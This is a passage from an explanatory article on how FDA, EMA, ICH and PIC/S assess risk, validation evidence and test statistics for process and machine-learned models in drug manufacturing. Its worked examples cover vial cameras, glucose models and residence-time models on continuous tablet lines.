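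Double counting is also possible under M15. ICH wants companies to rate the severity and likelihood of harm using all available information, including clinical data, which are also the evidence most likely to reduce a model's influence. Sometimes one trial does bear on both harm and influence. It might show that patients tolerate twice the proposed dose, which makes an error less harmful, and also measure how well the proposed dose works, which reduces the model's influence. Those are separate findings, and each deserves credit. But a company that simply cites the trial under both headings has not shown that the trial produced two separate findings.

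Later tests can also fail for the same reason as the model. In another case study, O'Connor and colleagues consider a learned model that compares measurements of a cell therapy with patients' outcomes to find out which properties of the cells are critical. They grade it as low risk, partly because it is used only in design or development. But manufacturers may use its results to decide what to test before releasing each batch, and O'Connor and colleagues raise the consequence rating to low-to-medium for this reason. If the model misses an important property, there may be no release test for it, so later testing would not correct the mistake. A low overall grade therefore looks hard to justify unless another study is also looking for critical properties.

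### When influence and consequence differ

Risk is low when influence and consequence are both low, and high when both are high. FDA grades the vial camera as medium risk because its influence is low and its consequence is high. ICH says that when the ratings differ, the result "may be driven by the most influential of the two items".

That wording leaves a lot open. The most influential item could be whichever has the higher rating, or whichever matters more in the particular case. "May" also allows a company to settle on something in between. M15 was not written for vial cameras, but the camera is a convenient way to compare the possible rules:

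| How the assessor grades the camera | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample test lowers influence, and the result is in between (FDA's answer) | Low | High | Medium |
| Sample test lowers influence, and the higher rating decides | Low | High | High |
| Sample test lowers influence, and influence decides | Low | High | Low |
| Sample test lowers both factors | Low | Low | Low |
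| No sample test | High | High | High |

The first four rows have the same camera, vials and sample test, but the grade can still be low, medium or high.

FDA's middle grade for the camera avoids the problems of always using the higher rating or always using the lower one. If the higher rating always decided, every model used in a dangerous decision would be high-risk, however many other tests informed that decision, so a manufacturer would gain nothing in the grading by adding an independent test. If the lower rating always decided, a model could heavily influence a life-or-death decision and still count as low-risk because one other source of evidence had lowered its influence rating. FDA does not publish a rule for every combination.

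The wording of the question can also change the risk grade. At EMA's meeting, Roche presented a learned model that predicts unwanted variants of an antibody while cells are producing it. Operators would use it to increase yield, and the variants had initially counted as critical quality attributes. Roche graded the model as low risk. According to EMA, Roche reasoned that the process would stay within ranges the company had already validated, a qualified person would oversee each decision, and separate laboratory tests would decide whether to release the product.

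A low grade is reasonable if the model is used to find the setting within the approved range that gives the most antibody, since even the wrong setting should give an acceptable product. A wrong answer would have much more serious consequences if the model were used to predict whether the variants will stay within their limits. Roche's grade therefore depends on the whole approved range being safe and on the software keeping the process inside it.

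Boehringer Ingelheim graded its mechanistic model of a purification step as medium. The company had used the model's predictions instead of experiments to decide which process settings were critical and what ranges were acceptable, though final tests on each batch remained. A higher grade than Roche's makes sense because this model helped set the process's operating limits, while Roche's could act only within existing limits.

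### Why regulators leave room for judgement

A fixed formula would make grades more consistent. Boehringer Ingelheim warned at the same meeting that different applicants may assess model risk inconsistently without more systematic guidance, and suggested adapting the V&V 40 method. Companies also have a reason to prefer low grades. According to EMA, Roche complained that keeping dossiers up to date is a significant burden, and asked for a category below low risk for models that would be left out of the dossier. EMA partly agreed, saying that companies need not submit anything about models that only monitor a process and have no part in decisions.

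Still, there is a good argument for judgement. Participants at the meeting pointed out that risk varies continuously, so three grades divide it crudely. Two models with the same grade may differ more in risk than two on either side of a boundary. A formula would hide this problem without fixing it. Its inputs would also be judgements, because somebody has to decide whether a sample of 20 vials makes the camera's influence low or medium. The answer depends on which faults the filling machine tends to produce, and an engineer who knows the machine can judge that better than someone writing a guideline.

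The models also vary widely. EFPIA compared a simple hybrid model for sealing blister packs with a simulation of an entire vaccine filling line, and argued that either could be low-risk, depending on its role. Most participants preferred a single framework for all types of model, with the details settled case by case. One suggestion for models with both a mechanistic and a learned part was to concentrate validation on whichever part people understand less. This is sensible advice, and a single grade for the whole model would not show which part needs more validation.

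In return, regulators ask companies to explain their ratings. ICH always expects a justification for each one, and FDA encourages companies to discuss the model risk with the agency before they carry out their validation plan. A written justification gives an assessor reasoning to challenge, which a bare "medium" does not. The reasoning would be easier to check if companies also had to list every safeguard they rely on, assign each one to influence or consequence, and state which of the model's errors it would catch. For the vial camera, that list would show that the sample test protects against a badly filled batch but does very little about a single badly filled vial.

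## What evidence must be shown before a model is accepted?

If a company used a model only to learn how its process behaves, it can usually describe the model to the regulator in a few paragraphs. It must submit far more if it wants to release tablets based on a model's prediction that they are good, instead of the usual laboratory test, including how it tested the model, on what data, and how large the prediction errors could be.

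EMA's 2024 text on process models ties the contents of the dossier to the risk grade:

| Risk grade | Typical use | What the company submits about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Learning how a process behaves | A general description of the model's type, purpose and use |
| Medium | Predicting a critical quality attribute that a sensor and a release test also check | A detailed description, with assumptions, the type of data used and a summary of the validation |
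| High | Replacing some of the tests on the finished product | Everything for medium risk, plus a full validation report |

Whatever the model's grade, EMA still expects ordinary process validation, in which the company makes batches and shows that they meet their limits. The dossier can therefore omit validation data for a low-risk model. If an engineer used a bad model to choose a mixing speed, for example, the problem should show up in the batches.

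The report on a high-risk model describes the data used to train the model, check it during development and test it at the end. The company gives the number of independent batches and the samples taken from each, and explains why they represent normal production. It also justifies its accuracy measures and acceptance criteria, compares the model's predictions with results from a reference method, and states the model's uncertainty and validity domain.

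Where relevant, EMA also wants to know the edge of failure, the conditions at which the model stops being good enough. The glucose model described earlier, which assumed a yield of 0.5 when the true yield was 0.4, reaches that edge at ten hours. To find it, an engineer would have to run a batch until the predictions failed, and would then see growth stop two and a half hours earlier than predicted. Companies can also look for weak points by simulating disturbances, but a simulation built on the model's own equations would repeat the yield error.

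The word "validation" can cause confusion. EMA uses "validation dataset" for data that developers check the model against while they are still building it, and "test dataset" for the final, external check. FDA calls the first dataset "tuning data". Good results on tuning data prove little, because the developers probably chose the version of the model that performed best on that data.

EMA lets companies keep the code and its verification records at the factory. ICH is a little more demanding about models used in drug development, and under M15 it expects companies to submit the data and relevant code or have them available for review. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since an inspector can ask for the factory's records too.

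### Setting the pass mark before the test

Under M15, a company verifies and validates a model and also assesses its applicability, which means whether the model and data are adequate for each intended use. The glucose model would fail this assessment if it were used to estimate when the glucose runs out, because nobody has measured any glucose.

ICH also wants companies to test how strongly the results depend on the model's parameters and assumptions. With a hybrid model, this check can mislead if the learned part isn't retrained. Correcting the glucose model's yield from 0.5 to 0.4 without retraining makes the fit worse, which looks like support for 0.5. With retraining, both yields fit perfectly, but the predicted time at which the glucose runs out changes from 12.5 hours to 10. Only the check with retraining shows that the data can't determine the yield. M15 doesn't go into this much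 detail.

ICH recommends that the company write its checks and criteria into an analysis plan before it opens the data or runs the analysis. Otherwise, a company whose model has a small average error but a few very large individual errors could decide afterwards that only the average matters.

The fourth of FDA's seven draft steps is to write a similar document, the credibility assessment plan, which FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss with it early. The first version needs only the question of interest, the context of use, the model risk and the proposed tests. Details of the model's structure, training and data can follow after FDA comments. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for all of these details, and it expects stricter acceptance criteria than for a low-risk one. The fifth step is to carry out the plan.

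None of these documents sets a general pass mark. One stakeholder suggested that EMA publish a table of standard performance measures, like the one for laboratory methods. Participants at EMA's 2024 meeting replied that models vary too much and that companies should justify their own choice. This seems right for the measures, but a company could still set an easy criterion. Writing the criterion down in advance only stops the company from relaxing it later.

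The EU's draft Annex 22, which would add a text on AI to the European rules on good manufacturing practice, partly answers this question. It would cover only trained models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. The European Commission and PIC/S, an association of authorities that inspect medicine factories, consulted on the draft in 2025. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that it drew about 1,300 comments. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, give early 2027 as the publication date.

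PIC/S's *Annex 22* requires, under the heading "No decrease", that a model's acceptance criteria be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. A company that wants to replace human inspectors with a camera therefore has to measure how many faults the inspectors miss. If they miss many, the minimum is low, but patients should be no worse off than before.

### Keeping the test data away from the developers

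Good test results mean little if the model was developed on the same data. FDA wants companies to explain how they kept the test data independent of the development data, for instance by using another clinical trial or different batches, and to justify any overlap. FDA also asks how well the reference method performs. If a laboratory assay is uncertain by 2%, a comparison with single assay results can't show that a model is accurate to 0.5%.

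PIC/S goes further by restricting who can see the test data. A company can collect these data after training or set them aside beforehand. If it sets them aside, the developers must never have had access to them, the system must log every access and change, and no copies may exist elsewhere. In a company too small to separate its staff this way, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. Physical objects should not normally be reused either, so a vial photographed for training should not appear in the final test, even in a new photograph.

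The test data must also cover rare cases. Under the draft, a company divides the possible inputs into subgroups, such as factory sites or types of defect, and tests the model on each one. It also has to make sure the labels are correct, perhaps by having several experts check them independently. PIC/S advises against using generative AI to produce test data or labels.

The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online what can happen when a subgroup is missing from the training data. A drug company had built an AI tool that read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. Several months of results showed that the tool had rated every problem at one site medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site,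 but this site did packaging. Its reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the tool relied on, so the tool scored them low.

This case also shows the risk of relying on human review. When a person acts on the model's output, FDA wants the company to test the person and the model as a team. That is sensible because a reviewer may catch the model's mistakes, or may abandon a correct judgement because the model's output seems plausible. But a team test using only reports from the sterile site would probably have gone well. The company needed to include packaging reports in the test, whether or not a person reviewed the model's output.

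PIC/S would let a company test a model less if an operator makes the final decision, but the company then has to monitor the operator's training and consistency, and may need someone to review every output. Reviewing every output was not enough for Bhandari's client, because the pattern was visible only across many reports.

### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a model passes every test. How low is its failure rate? Let p be the chance that it fails on any one use, and n the number of independent tests. The chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n. If this is 0.05 or less, a model with that failure rate would get through at most one time in twenty. The company can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. The condition is

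(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For p = 5%, 58 tests give 0.051, which is just too high, and 59 give 0.048. So 59 clean tests in a row support only the claim "below 5%". Stronger claims need many more:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Failure rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 5% of the time takes 59 tests with no failures, or 93 with one failure if the company decided beforehand to allow one. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this particular model fails less than 5% of the time, which would also depend on what people knew about the model before the test.

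PIC/S wants the test set and its subgroups to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% at each of five sites, a company would need 59 tests without a failure at each site, or 295 in total.

The tests also have to be independent. Testing fifty-nine tablets from one batch provides a lot of evidence about that batch but very little about the next one, which may use a different delivery of powder. This is a good reason for EMA to ask for the number of batches as well as the number of samples.

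By this rule, the single technical run that confirmed the freeze-drying model was very weak evidence, because one clean test supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 95%. At up to $1 million a run, 59 runs could cost $59 million, so no one will do that many. The case for the model rested mostly on well-known physics and small-scale experiments.

Boehringer Ingelheim made a general version of this argument at EMA's meeting, saying that evidence for a mechanistic model can include results from earlier projects, plausible parameter values and a good fit to complex behaviour during development. That's reasonable for equations that many people have tested elsewhere. A good fit is much weaker evidence for a hybrid with a flexible learned part. Results from earlier projects would also have to support the learned part, but they often can't because companies train it on data from the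 new product.

### Limited knowledge and natural variation

A pass/fail result leaves out how far each prediction was from the measurement, which the company usually knows. For a high-risk model, EMA wants the stated uncertainty to cover two sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from natural variation, such as differences between batches, and remains even with more data.

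In an invented example, a model predicts that granules will leave a dryer with an average moisture of 2.0%. The company has measured 25 batches, whose moisture follows a bell curve with an average of 2.0% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval shows how well the company knows the average, while a tolerance interval shows, with 95% confidence, where 95% of individual batches will fall.

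| Batches measured | Confidence interval for the average | Tolerance interval for 95% of batches |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.92–2.08% | 1.47–2.53% |
| 100 | 1.96–2.04% | 1.55–2.45% |

Four times as much data halves the width of the confidence interval but barely changes the tolerance interval. If granules above 2.4% spoil the tablets, the confidence interval looks reassuring, while the tolerance interval shows that the company can't yet rule out a problem. ISPE told EMA's meeting that confidence intervals are usually insufficient for this reason, and EMA suggests tolerance intervals.

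Measured values can also support a stronger claim than passes and failures. If all 25 batches pass, that shows only that the failure rate is below about 11%. If the limits for moisture were 1.4% and 2.6%, just outside the tolerance interval, the measurements from the same 25 batches would support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%. This stronger claim assumes that the values follow a bell curve, which is hardest to check for the rare extreme batches that matter most.

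ISPE would include errors in the model's input measurements in the total uncertainty, then compare that total with the product's limits. The comparison might show a 20% chance that the product falls outside them. That chance could be acceptable for a low-risk use, where something else would catch the problem, but hardly ever for a high-risk one.

These calculations count only what the modeller treats as uncertain, a weakness that matters a great deal for hybrids. ISPE lists a wrong choice of equation as a separate kind of error, to check after training. In the glucose model, the engineer enters the yield as exactly 0.5, so the model predicts with almost no uncertainty that the glucose will run out at 12.5 hours. It actually runs out at 10 hours. If the engineer instead entered the yield as between 0.3 and 0.5 and retrained the model for each value, the predictions would range from 7.5 to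 12.5 hours, which is much less precise but includes the true time.

Hovione, a contract manufacturer, presented a hybrid model of a powder dryer at EMA's meeting. A learned model estimates the solvent left in the powder from near-infrared sensor readings. A mechanistic model also estimates it from the process settings, and the software keeps adjusting the mechanistic model's parameters to agree with the sensor. A Kalman filter, a standard method for weighing estimates by their uncertainty, then combines the two into one estimate with lower uncertainty than either.

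Hovione proposed validating each part separately. Existing standards cover the near-infrared model, and V&V 40 would cover the mechanistic one, with evidence from past data, simulations and new experiments where necessary. For the part that adjusts the parameters, the company would justify the need to change them and set an upper limit on the uncertainty of the combined estimate.

The limit is a good idea, but it works only if the calculated uncertainty is right. Combining two estimates that are each uncertain by 1 unit reduces the uncertainty to about 0.7 if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it at all if they share the same error. Here the software tunes the mechanistic model to the sensor, so a sensor that reads too low could pull both estimates down while the calculated uncertainty stayed small. An assessor would want to see both estimates compared with laboratory measurements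 of solvent.

### Reasons and confidence scores

A model can get the right answers for bad reasons. When a critical model is tested, the PIC/S draft wants the system to record which features of the data contributed to each result, and someone to review those features before approving the test. It mentions SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input affected an output, and heat maps for images. If a heat map showed that a model checking the liquid level in vials was reacting to the label instead, that would be a reason to reject the model even if it had passed every test.

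The review depends on how well the reviewer can judge which reasons are sensible. An expert looking at reports from the sterile site would probably have accepted Bhandari's tool using the word "sterile" as a good sign of a serious problem. Feature attribution wouldn't reveal the wrong yield in the glucose model either, since the learned part could be using all the right inputs.

PIC/S also wants companies to log a confidence score for each prediction where they can, and to consider having the model return "undecided" when the score is very low. This is sensible if a competent person handles the undecided cases. But the undecided option also makes accuracy easy to inflate, because a model that sets aside every difficult vial will do very well on the rest. The acceptance criteria should limit how many cases the model may leave undecided. The confidence scores need testing too. Of the vials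 that a camera accepts with a score of 90%, about nine in ten should turn out to be good.

### From small equipment to a full-size plant

Companies do most of their experiments on small equipment, where a spoiled batch is cheap. If a high-risk model is built on laboratory or pilot data, EMA regards its validity at commercial scale as a key issue. For medium-risk models, EMA decides case by case. The company can show that the model doesn't depend on scale, test it at commercial scale, or do both.

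Whether small-scale evidence applies at full scale depends largely on which physical effects are included in the learned part. For example, suppose a factory tank loses heat through its walls and is ten times larger in every dimension than the laboratory tank. It holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall area, so it has a tenth as much wall per litre. If the modeller fitted a constant for heat loss per litre in the laboratory, the model will overestimate heat loss in the factory about tenfold. If the equations include the wall area and the fitted constant is per square metre, most of this error disappears. Some may remain because liquid moves past the walls differently in a large tank.

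A neural network trained only on small tanks can't learn the effect of the ratio of wall to liquid, since that ratio never changed in its data. The strongest argument for using a hybrid model across scales is that the equations handle everything that changes with size, so the learned part only has to describe something that doesn't, such as how fast a cell uses glucose at a given concentration. Even then, the model can fail if a large tank mixes poorly and the cells in one part of it run short of glucose. Amgen told EMA's meeting about a mixing model built on conservation equations that apply at different scales, which it has used to investigate manufacturing problems and move processes between sites. That is close to the easiest case, and drug crystallisation is much harder.

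Small-scale runs are useful even when they aren't enough on their own to justify accepting a model. A company can use them to test extreme settings that it would never risk with a commercial batch, then do a few full-size runs at ordinary settings to check that the model's predictions still hold. However, neither set of runs would reveal a failure that occurs only at extreme settings in large equipment.

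EMA may ask for a protocol for checking the model at full scale. The protocol gives the measures and acceptance criteria, the amount of new independent data, and how long the company will run ordinary tests in parallel with the model. Some of this checking can happen after approval, but the submission must include enough evidence that the model suits its use. In its examples, EMA classes a mechanistic model used to speed up the scaling of a biological process as low-risk. The company still has to validate the full-size process, which should expose a poor prediction before it harms a patient, though the company would lose time and money.

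### When the evidence falls short

In the sixth step of its draft, FDA asks the company to write up the results and describe every departure from the plan. The company discusses with FDA whether to submit this report or keep it for inspectors. PIC/S would require a company to investigate and give a full justification if it failed its criteria or left out any test data.

The last step is to decide whether the model is good enough. If it isn't, FDA lists five options. FDA doesn't apply them to its own examples, but they are easy to picture for Drug A, where a model was to decide which trial participants could go home after the dose:

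- The company could give the model less influence by adding other evidence, such as a blood test that also predicts the reaction.
- It could test the model more rigorously, or add development data.
- It could add controls that reduce the risk, such as an alarm for everyone who goes home.
- It could try a different kind of model.
- It could give up the proposed use or narrow it, perhaps keeping everyone in the clinic for 12 hours and using the model only after that.

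The first option does not improve the model's accuracy, so the blood test has to be good at finding the people the model misses. If both depend on the same liver measurement, they may miss the same people.

Each time a company tests a new or retrained model, it has another chance to pass a bad one by luck. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing the final test, and the company tests ten bad models, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Reusing the old test data can raise that chance, because developers learn from each failure what the test contains. PIC/S wants companies to record which data they used for testing, when, and how many times. An assessor who sees 59 results with no failures should ask for that record, since a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

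## Can a model replace physical testing on a tablet line?

Some tablet factories already use a hybrid model to decide which tablets to throw away. But the FDA does not accept such a model as the only check on the powder inside the line, and in 2025 three industry groups told the agency it was being too strict.

### How powder moves through the line

In a traditional tablet factory, operators blend a whole batch of powder, then stop and test it before they press any tablets. On a continuous line, powder enters at one end while tablets leave at the other, with no pause for testing, and it may not be practical to take the material out between steps.

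*Development and Use of a Residence Time Distribution (RTD) Model Control Strategy* (Hurley, Tantuccio and colleagues, 2022) describes a line at the drug company Merck that handles 15 to 90 kilograms an hour. Six feeders supply the ingredients, and each tracks the weight of its contents and adjusts its screw speed to keep the flow steady. The drug and most other ingredients go into one blender, and two lubricants join them in a second. The mixture then passes an infrared probe on its way into the tablet press.

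Suppose the drug feeder delivers too little for half a minute. Some of the affected powder moves through the blenders faster than the rest, so the shortfall reaches the press over several minutes and is spread across more tablets, each missing less of the drug. Operators in a batch plant could set aside one container, but *Continuous Manufacturing of Small Molecule Solid Oral Dosage Forms* explains that on a continuous line the affected material lies along a stretch of the process, and operators have to work out where it begins and ends.

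They do this with the residence time distribution, a curve that describes how long powder stays in the line. To measure it, engineers run the line steadily, drop in a small amount of extra drug as a tracer, and record the tracer's concentration C(t) at the outlet. Dividing by the total gives the curve:

E(t) = C(t) / ∫ C(t) dt

The average of this curve is the mean residence time. Once engineers have the curve, they can predict the drug content of the tablets from what the feeders delivered earlier:

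c_out(t) = ∫ E(s) · c_in(t − s) ds

A tablet's drug content is a weighted average of the feed over the past few minutes, with weights given by E. Merck's software takes a new reading from the feeders every second. If the prediction goes outside its limits, the line rejects the tablets. Krull, Pavurala and O'Connor (2022), in *Leveraging Residence Time Distribution (RTD) Models to Understand Ingredient and Process Impacts*, explain that this requires knowing when the first affected powder will reach the reject point and when the last of it will have passed.

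O'Connor and colleagues class this as a hybrid model. The mechanistic part is conservation of mass, since the drug that goes in must come out. The learned part is the shape of the curve, which engineers fit to tracer data because it depends on the powder, the blades and the speed of the line. Merck's team described each mixer as a fixed delay followed by two well-mixed tanks, then fitted a formula for how the mean residence time changes with flow rate and blade speed.

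The individual fitted constants are not very reliable. Merck's team found that the data did not determine two separate tank sizes well, so it set the two sizes equal. Krull and colleagues at FDA fitted two standard formulas to data from their own blender, and both matched about equally well. They warn that a good fit doesn't mean the parameters are accurate. Uncertain constants matter less here than they did for the glucose tank, because the decision to reject tablets depends on the whole curve and not on any one constant. But the curve can also be inaccurate. At one high blade speed, Merck's fitted curve missed the measured peak.

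### What the published tests found

Merck's team tested the model by raising and lowering the drug content between 85% and 115% of its target, at three flow rates. The team collected tablets when 10%, 50% and 90% of each change should have reached them, and compared laboratory results with the model's predictions. Over 54 samples, the root mean square error was 1.4% of the target. The team had set a maximum acceptable error of 6% beforehand.

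This is a good test because it checked the predictions while the drug content was changing, when the residence time matters most. But the 54 samples came from step tests at only three flow rates, so they cannot be treated as 54 independent trials when estimating a failure rate. Each laboratory result was also an average of ten tablets, which hides differences between neighbouring tablets.

The pass mark also affected routine production. The company wanted individual tablets to stay between 85% and 115% of the target with 95% confidence, so it moved the model's rejection limits inwards:

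lower limit = 85% + 1.645 · √(e² + w²)

Here e is the model's error and w is the variation in tablet weight. For e, Merck's team used the 6% pass mark rather than the 1.4% it had achieved. If w is ignored, the limits are about 95% and 105%, whereas an error of 1.4% would have given about 87% and 113%. Under this rule, a company that sets an easy pass mark has to throw away more tablets, which partly solves the problem of companies choosing their own criteria.

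Another team built a model with only three adjustable parameters, mostly tied to the equipment, so that a factory could use it for different products. *Soft sensor for real-time estimation of tablet potency* (2021) reports close agreement with laboratory results across the same 85% to 115% range. According to O'Connor and colleagues, the model's error was below 1.5% at steady state over a wide range of operating conditions and materials. While the drug content was changing, the measured values stayed within the model's confidence limits.

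A small error at steady state is evidence that the feeders and the mass balance are accurate, but not that the model has the right residence time. If the feed has been constant for long enough, the output equals the input whatever the residence time is, because the weights in E always add up to one. The results during changes are the ones that test the residence time, though staying within confidence limits is weaker evidence if the limits are wide.

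### When powder sticks to the walls

A simple example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong after a model has passed its tests. The line has one well-mixed tank that holds 1.5 kg of powder. Powder flows through it at 25 grams per second (90 kg an hour), so the mean residence time τ is 1,500 / 25 = 60 seconds. This is realistic, since Merck measured 57 seconds in its first blender at the same flow rate and a medium blade speed.

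The drug content of the feed now falls by 20% for 30 seconds. While the feed is low, the drug content of the output dips by

20% × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

After 30 seconds the dip is 20% × (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 7.9%. Then the feed recovers and the dip fades. If the line rejects tablets more than 10% low, it can keep all the tablets made during the dip.

But suppose powder has stuck to the walls and half of the tank no longer mixes. Only 750 grams are moving, so the true mean residence time is 30 seconds, and the dip reaches 20% × (1 − e^(−1)) = 12.6%. The model still uses 60 seconds.

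| Seconds since the feed fell | Dip the model predicts | Real dip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 12.6% |
| 40 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| 60 | 4.8% | 4.7% |

The real dip is larger than 10% for about 16 seconds. At 250 milligrams a tablet, the line passes roughly 1,600 tablets it should have rejected.

Other measurements on the line could easily miss the fault. The feeders work normally apart from the one dip, which the model already accounts for. The stuck powder is still in the tank, so a scale under the tank would give the same reading as before. The average drug content is unchanged because the same amount of drug is missing either way and only the spread differs. A final laboratory test would probably miss the fault too, because a random sample of 30 from the 3.6 million tablets made in a ten-hour run would have about a 1% chance of including a bad one.

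With a wide safety margin, such as Merck's limit of about 5%, the line would have rejected these tablets, since even the unchanged model predicts a dip of 7.9%. The margin also gives some protection against worse clogging. A tank can only smooth out a dip, so the tablets can never be further off target than the feed was. A 30-second dip escapes rejection under a 5% limit only if the feed fell by less than 12.7%, so the tablets would stay within 15% of the target even if the tank stopped mixing entirely.

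Shorter dips are more dangerous. The model would pass a 10-second fall of up to about 33%, because it calculates that the tank would smooth out most of it. If about three-quarters of the tank had clogged, some of those tablets would contain more than 15% too little drug. The margin also doesn't protect against powder that sticks to the wall and later comes loose. A lump of nearly pure drug could end up in a handful of tablets while every feeder reading looked normal.

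The line smooths out feed errors more when it runs more slowly. Merck's team calculated that, at the lowest flow rate and blade speeds, the whole line would keep tablets within 5% of the target even if the feed were 30% off for 200 seconds. But running slowly also leaves more powder in the blenders, which the company can't recover at the end of a run.

### What an infrared probe adds

An in-line near-infrared probe shines light on the moving powder and estimates the drug content from the reflected light. This is a physical measurement, but it relies on a learned model to convert the spectrum into a concentration. Merck's team calibrated its probe on 337 samples, with a typical error of 2.6% of the target. The residence time model had an error of 1.4%. The two figures come from different kinds of test, but the probe was no more accurate than the model it might be used to check.

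The probe is useful because it fails for different reasons than the model does. Stuck powder changes how long material stays in the tank, which makes the model's prediction wrong but doesn't affect how the remaining powder reflects light. In the example, the model predicts a dip of 7.9% and the probe should read about 12.6%. With a typical error of 2.6%, one reading might not be enough to show that the prediction is wrong, but several in a row would be. The readings have to be frequent, because an operator who sampled one tablet every three minutes would have only about a 9% chance of catching the 16 bad seconds.

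Comparing the model with the probe is a useful test only when something disturbs the feed. While the feed is steady, both give 100%, even if half of the tank is clogged, so weeks of agreement are poor evidence that the residence time is still right. A factory can create a disturbance by deliberately lowering the drug content for a short time. O'Connor and colleagues suggest running this test after a change to the model's inputs, such as a new mixer geometry. They would grade the change by its effect on the model and on the product.

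A sticky powder could interfere with both the blender and the sensor meant to detect problems in the blender. *Real Time Monitoring of Powder Mass Flowrates for Plant Wide Control* (2021) tested a sensor that tracks the flow of powder leaving a blender, and its main caveat is that the powder must flow well enough not to foul the walls of the transfer pipe.

Some engineers merge the two estimates. O'Connor and colleagues describe a line where combining a mechanistic model with infrared readings estimated drug content more accurately than before, judged against laboratory measurements. Recording the separate estimates as well would be wise, because a disagreement between them can be the sign of a clogged tank, and merging them can hide it.

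The tank example supports EMA's grading of these models as medium risk with an in-line infrared probe and high risk without any related measurement. Without the probe, nothing in the line would probably catch the 1,600 tablets. EMA doesn't rule out removing the probe, but the company would then have to submit a full validation report.

### FDA's objection to using a model alone

FDA is stricter. A federal regulation, 21 CFR 211.110, requires manufacturers to test or examine the material in each batch during production, and requires their quality staff to approve or reject it. FDA interprets the rule quite flexibly in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110*. A company doesn't have to remove a sample if it can measure the powder inside the line. It can also check the mixing at the tablet press, or after the press has made the tablets.

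This flexibility doesn't extend to a company that wants to predict that its powder is evenly mixed without testing or examining it. FDA knew of no process model whose assumptions stay valid in routine manufacturing and that lets the manufacturer detect when an assumption fails. The model of the clogged tank, which resembles FDA's own example, meets neither condition. FDA concluded that a company relying only on current process models would not satisfy the regulation. The draft guidance isn't binding, but the regulation is, so a company that ignored the draft would be taking a risk.

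How much this rules out depends on what counts as relying only on a model. FDA would accept a model combined with tests of the material, or with "process monitoring (including process inputs and outputs)", where that is scientifically appropriate. A residence time model already uses live feeder weights, which are process inputs, so a company could argue that it meets the condition without an infrared probe. But the feeder weights look normal when the tank clogs, so this would satisfy the draft's wording but not its purpose. FDA could usefully state that the monitoring must be able to reveal a failed assumption.

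Merck's case doesn't settle whether a model can replace physical testing. Hurley and colleagues report that regulatory authorities accepted their strategy, in which the model rejects tablets, but they don't name the authorities or say whether the infrared probe stayed in routine use. In *How Raw Material Attributes and Process Parameters Affect the Global Residence Time* (2017), Hurley was already studying a residence time model as a way to control a line without measuring the blend directly.

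FDA expects companies to rely more on models as the science improves, and asks companies with other approaches to contact it early. FDA lists the text as a draft that is not for implementation, and does not seem to have published a final version.

### The industry's reply

The trade groups PhRMA (large drug companies) and BIO (biotechnology companies) and the engineering society ISPE all objected. They argued that a process model alone can be enough to show that a batch is uniform, according to *Advanced manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2025).

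PhRMA said that FDA's position contradicts ICH guidelines, from which it quoted the claim that process models give "superior assurance of product quality". This argument is weak because a model can improve assurance when added to other controls and still not be enough on its own. PhRMA and ISPE also warned that the exclusion could hold back new manufacturing methods well beyond continuous lines. They may be right, but this drawback doesn't show that FDA's position is wrong. ISPE wanted FDA to delete or substantially rewrite the passage.

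BIO's objection is the best of the three. It complained that FDA rules out these strategies categorically, and asked for an approach based on science and risk. The draft does apply the same standard to every drug, which is odd for an agency that grades models by the harm they could do. A drug that is still safe and effective at 80% of its dose needs less protection than one with a narrow margin. A company might also show that a failed assumption would do no harm, as with the 30-second dip and the 5% limit, and then detecting the failure would matter much less. FDA's two conditions don't allow for that argument. A company making it would still have to deal with short dips and with lumps of drug that fall from the walls.

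None of the groups named a model that meets FDA's conditions, at least in the comments that Eglovitch quotes. O'Connor and colleagues report that the three-parameter model's software recognises certain operating events and adjusts the model to match, which goes some way towards meeting those conditions. However, the designers had to know about an event in advance to program a response, and FDA is most worried about disturbances that nobody planned for.

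### Replacing infrared with a scale

Regulators have let a company replace an infrared test with another physical measurement. *Process Control of Drug Product Continuous Manufacturing Operations* (Medendorp, Shapally and colleagues, 2020) describes a Vertex tablet that contains two drugs. On the tablet's production line, granules moved from a dryer to a mill in portions of about 815 grams, one every three minutes. Sometimes part of a portion stayed behind. If the line then added the usual amount of drug-free ingredients, the tablets would contain too little of both drugs. Vertex therefore tested one tablet from every portion with an infrared instrument.

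It later proposed to rely on weighing. A scale weighs each portion of granules, and a feeder adds the other ingredients in proportion to that weight. The line rejects a portion if the granules are more than 20% off their expected weight or the added ingredients are more than 13% off theirs. Even a 13% error in the weight of the added ingredients changes the drug content by only about 2.5%, because they are a small part of the tablet.

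Over ten batches, the two methods gave average drug contents within 2% of each other. FDA, EMA and Canada's regulator each asked one round of questions, including how the company had justified its weight limits, and were satisfied with the answers. Australia, Israel and Switzerland also approved the change.

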